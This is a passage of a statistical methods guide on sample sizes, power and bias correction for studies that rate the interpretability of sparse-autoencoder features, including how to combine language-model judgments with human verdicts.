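from math import ceil, sqrt
from scipy.stats import norm

def features_per_group(p1, p2, alpha=0.05, power=0.8):
    za, zb = norm.ppf(1 - alpha / 2), norm.ppf(power)
    m = (p1 + p2) / 2
    top = (za * sqrt(2 * m * (1 - m))
           + zb * sqrt(p1 * (1 - p1) + p2 * (1 - p2)))
    return ceil((top / (p1 - p2)) ** 2)

features_per_group(0.8, 0.9)            # 199
features_per_group(20 / 60, 25 / 60)    # 529
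```

| True shares | Features per group | Where such a gap appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 97% | 30 | Layers 7 and 2 of GPT-2 Small |
| 35% and 60% | 62 | Ordinary and SoLU models up to 40 layers |
| 60% and 80% | 82 | Layers 8 and 5 of GPT-2 Small |
| 80% and 90% | 199 | |
| 33% and 42% | 529 | Ordinary and SoLU models with 64 layers |
| 76% and 82% | 723 | Autoencoder and transcoder |
| 80% and 85% | 906 | |

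The table uses unrounded shares where the counts are known. Fisher's exact test needs roughly $2/|p_1-p_2|$ more features per group, so about 219 instead of 199 for shares of 80% and 90%.

Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many features. With 60 neurons per model, the SoLU study was almost exactly the right size to detect a gain of 25 points, but its power to detect a gain of 8 points was about 15%. With 30 features per layer, a study could reliably distinguish a layer with a true share of 80% only from one below about 46%. Even a comparison with a layer in which every feature is interpretable would fall short of 80% power, which requires 35 features per layer. At five minutes per feature, comparing 80% with 90% would take one rater about 33 hours.

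A researcher who only wants to estimate a single share can plan for a margin of error $m$, the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval. The normal approximation gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

For a share near 80%, a margin of 10 points takes 62 features and a margin of 5 points takes 246. Clopper–Pearson intervals need about 72 and 266 by Thulin's formula. Krishnamoorthy and Peng, in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, calculated sample sizes from the exact binomial probabilities. For a true share of 60% and a margin of 5 points, they found that the Wilson interval needs 365 observations and Clopper–Pearson needs 386. The difference of 21 is close to $1/m = 1/0.05 = 20$, as Thulin's result predicts.

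Comparing a share with a fixed value takes fewer features than comparing two samples, because only one of the two values has sampling error. Krishnamoorthy and Peng calculate that 30 observations are enough for a two-sided test to distinguish a true share of 75% from 50% with 80% power. A comparison with 50% tests the claim that most features in a dictionary are interpretable. With 30 features, the lower Clopper–Pearson limit exceeds 50% when raters judge at least 21 interpretable. This happens in 80% of samples if the true share is 75%, but in only 36% if it is 65%. Thirty features are therefore too few to reliably show that a narrow majority is interpretable.

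The same paper shows that power doesn't always rise with the sample size. Counts are whole numbers, so one additional feature can raise the number of yes verdicts the test requires and lower the power slightly. A researcher should check the exact power for the planned $n$ rather than rely on the formula alone.

### Getting more from the raters' time

Most studies can't afford 200 features per group, so it is worth designing them to get as much information as possible from each verdict.

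Before judging begins, a team can decide how many features to inspect, which comparison is the main one, how to count a "maybe", and how small a difference would count as similar. Fixing the number of features matters because repeated testing raises the error rate. If a team tests after each 20% of its planned sample and stops as soon as the p-value is below 0.05, it will find a difference in about 14% of studies where none exists, instead of 5%.

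The plan can also cover how to divide the sample between dictionaries. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied the same problem for language-model benchmarks, where many questions share a source. For samples of 100 school mathematics problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems were built on 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they were built on 10.

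He then tested whether pilot data could predict this loss of precision. He predicted from a pilot on 15 other questions that concentrating the problems would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49. The measured factor was 3.52. Both figures are medians over 20 ways of splitting the data, and individual predictions were off by up to 16%. The textbook design effect gave only 2.77, because it doesn't account for drawing the templates without replacement from a small pool. His results concern right-or-wrong answers, but the calculation also applies to verdicts on features.

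For features, the sources could be training runs. Suppose again that the true share averages 80% across runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a team can inspect 60 features. If all 60 come from one autoencoder, the standard deviation of the observed share is 7.2 points. It falls to 5.5 points with 10 features from each of six autoencoders, and to 5.2 with two from each of thirty. Most of this reduction comes from training the first few extra autoencoders. Jin and colleagues trained with five different random seeds to check their automated results, so this is feasible for small models.

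If each rater judges equally many features from both designs, differences in the raters' strictness can't be mistaken for a difference between the designs. Matching raters this way also reduces random error, to the extent that verdicts within a pair agree more than verdicts from different pairs. If the verdicts within a pair have a correlation of 0.2, comparing shares of 80% and 90% takes about 160 pairs, instead of 199 features per group without matching.

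Stratified sampling means dividing the dictionary into groups and drawing a fixed number of features from each. This prevents a sample from containing, for example, unusually many rare features by chance. In the invented dictionary described earlier, raters would accept most of the frequent features but fewer than half of the rare ones. If a team samples each group in proportion to its size, the variance of the observed share falls by 16%, so 60 features provide as much information as 71 drawn without regard to group. The ordinary binomial interval doesn't reflect this gain, so it is slightly too wide.

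The Gated and JumpReLU studies sampled features evenly across sites and layers, which is also a form of stratification. Sampling an equal number of features from each autoencoder estimates the average of the autoencoders' shares. If the dictionaries differ in size, this average is not the share among all their features combined.

### Correcting automated scores with human verdicts

Language models can judge far more features than people can. Besides collecting 405 human ratings, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had Google's Gemini Flash explain 1,000 features from each of 154 autoencoders, then predict the activations from the explanations. The predictions scored slightly better on average for JumpReLU autoencoders than for Gated ones, a difference too small for their human study to detect. The scores varied much more within each architecture than between architectures, and an untrained autoencoder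 with random directions also scored clearly above zero.

A large sample of features judged by a language model has little sampling error, but the judgments may have a bias that doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Some of this bias cancels in a comparison if the model makes the same errors for both designs. The errors can differ, for example if one design has more features of a kind that the model overrates.

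Researchers usually check the automated judge against people. Jin and colleagues scored 128 features per autoencoder with GPT-5-mini and reported how well it matched their annotators. They also repeated the scoring with GPT-5, and the two models' scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, though the models could still share a bias. The comparison with annotators provides evidence about bias, but Jin and colleagues did not use it to adjust the scores.

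Prediction-powered inference is a method that makes this adjustment. Suppose a language model gives a verdict $a_i$ on each of $N$ features, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and people give verdicts $h_j$ on a random sample of $n$ of them. The estimate of the share that people would accept is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - a_j)$$

The first term is the automated share. The second is the average difference between the human and automated verdicts, and adding it removes the bias. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, nearly all of the variance comes from the second term, so the method helps if the differences $h_j - a_j$ vary less than the human verdicts.

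Suppose a language model accepts 82% of 10,000 features, and people judge a random 60 of them. Among these 60, the model accepts seven that people reject and rejects two that people accept. The average difference between people's verdicts and the model's is $-5/60$, or −8.3 points, so the corrected estimate is 73.7%. If people accept 46 of the 60, their verdicts alone would give an estimate of 76.7%.

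| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts only | 76.7% | 5.5 points |
| Automated verdicts only | 82% | 0.4 points, plus an unknown bias |
| Automated verdicts with human correction | 73.7% | 4.9 points |

With the correction, the 60 human verdicts give about as much precision as 75 would without it. The gain is modest because the model and the people disagree on 15% of the features. When the true share is 80%, a human verdict has a variance of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. If errors in the two directions are equally common, the variance of the difference between the model's verdict and the human one equals the rate of disagreement, so the method gains nothing at a disagreement rate of 16%. At 5%, 30 human verdicts would give as much precision as 96 without the correction.

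In the 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, one researcher disagreed with the automated verdict on 2 of 40 features, or 5%. The Clopper–Pearson interval for that rate runs from about 1% to 17%.

In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, the language model and the panel of psychologists disagreed on 218 of the 723 candidate features (30%). The variance of the difference between their verdicts is 0.26, while that of the panel's verdicts is 0.15. By the formula above, the simple version with 100 human verdicts would give only as precise an estimate as 59 human verdicts alone.

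A refined version avoids this loss by multiplying the automated verdicts by a coefficient $\lambda$ in both terms. With the best $\lambda$, the variance is $1-r^2$ times that of the human verdicts alone, where $r$ is the correlation between the human and automated verdicts. For the psychologists and the language model, $r$ is 0.35 and the best $\lambda$ is 0.28, so 100 human verdicts combined with the automated ones give the same precision as 114 human verdicts alone. Jin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between human and GPT-5-mini scores. That correlation would raise the 114 to about 220, but their scores measure how well an explanation predicts activations, not whether a feature is interpretable.

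Both versions usually rely on a normal approximation for the interval, so they share the Wald interval's weakness in small samples. If people and the language model agree on all 30 features in a sample, the estimated variance of the correction is zero, even though the true disagreement rate could be as high as 11.6%. In that case a researcher can apply Clopper–Pearson to the disagreement rate. The share of features that people would accept can't differ from the automated share by more than this rate, so it lies within 11.6 points of the automated share. This bound is looser than the normal approximation's, but it still works when the sample contains no disagreements.
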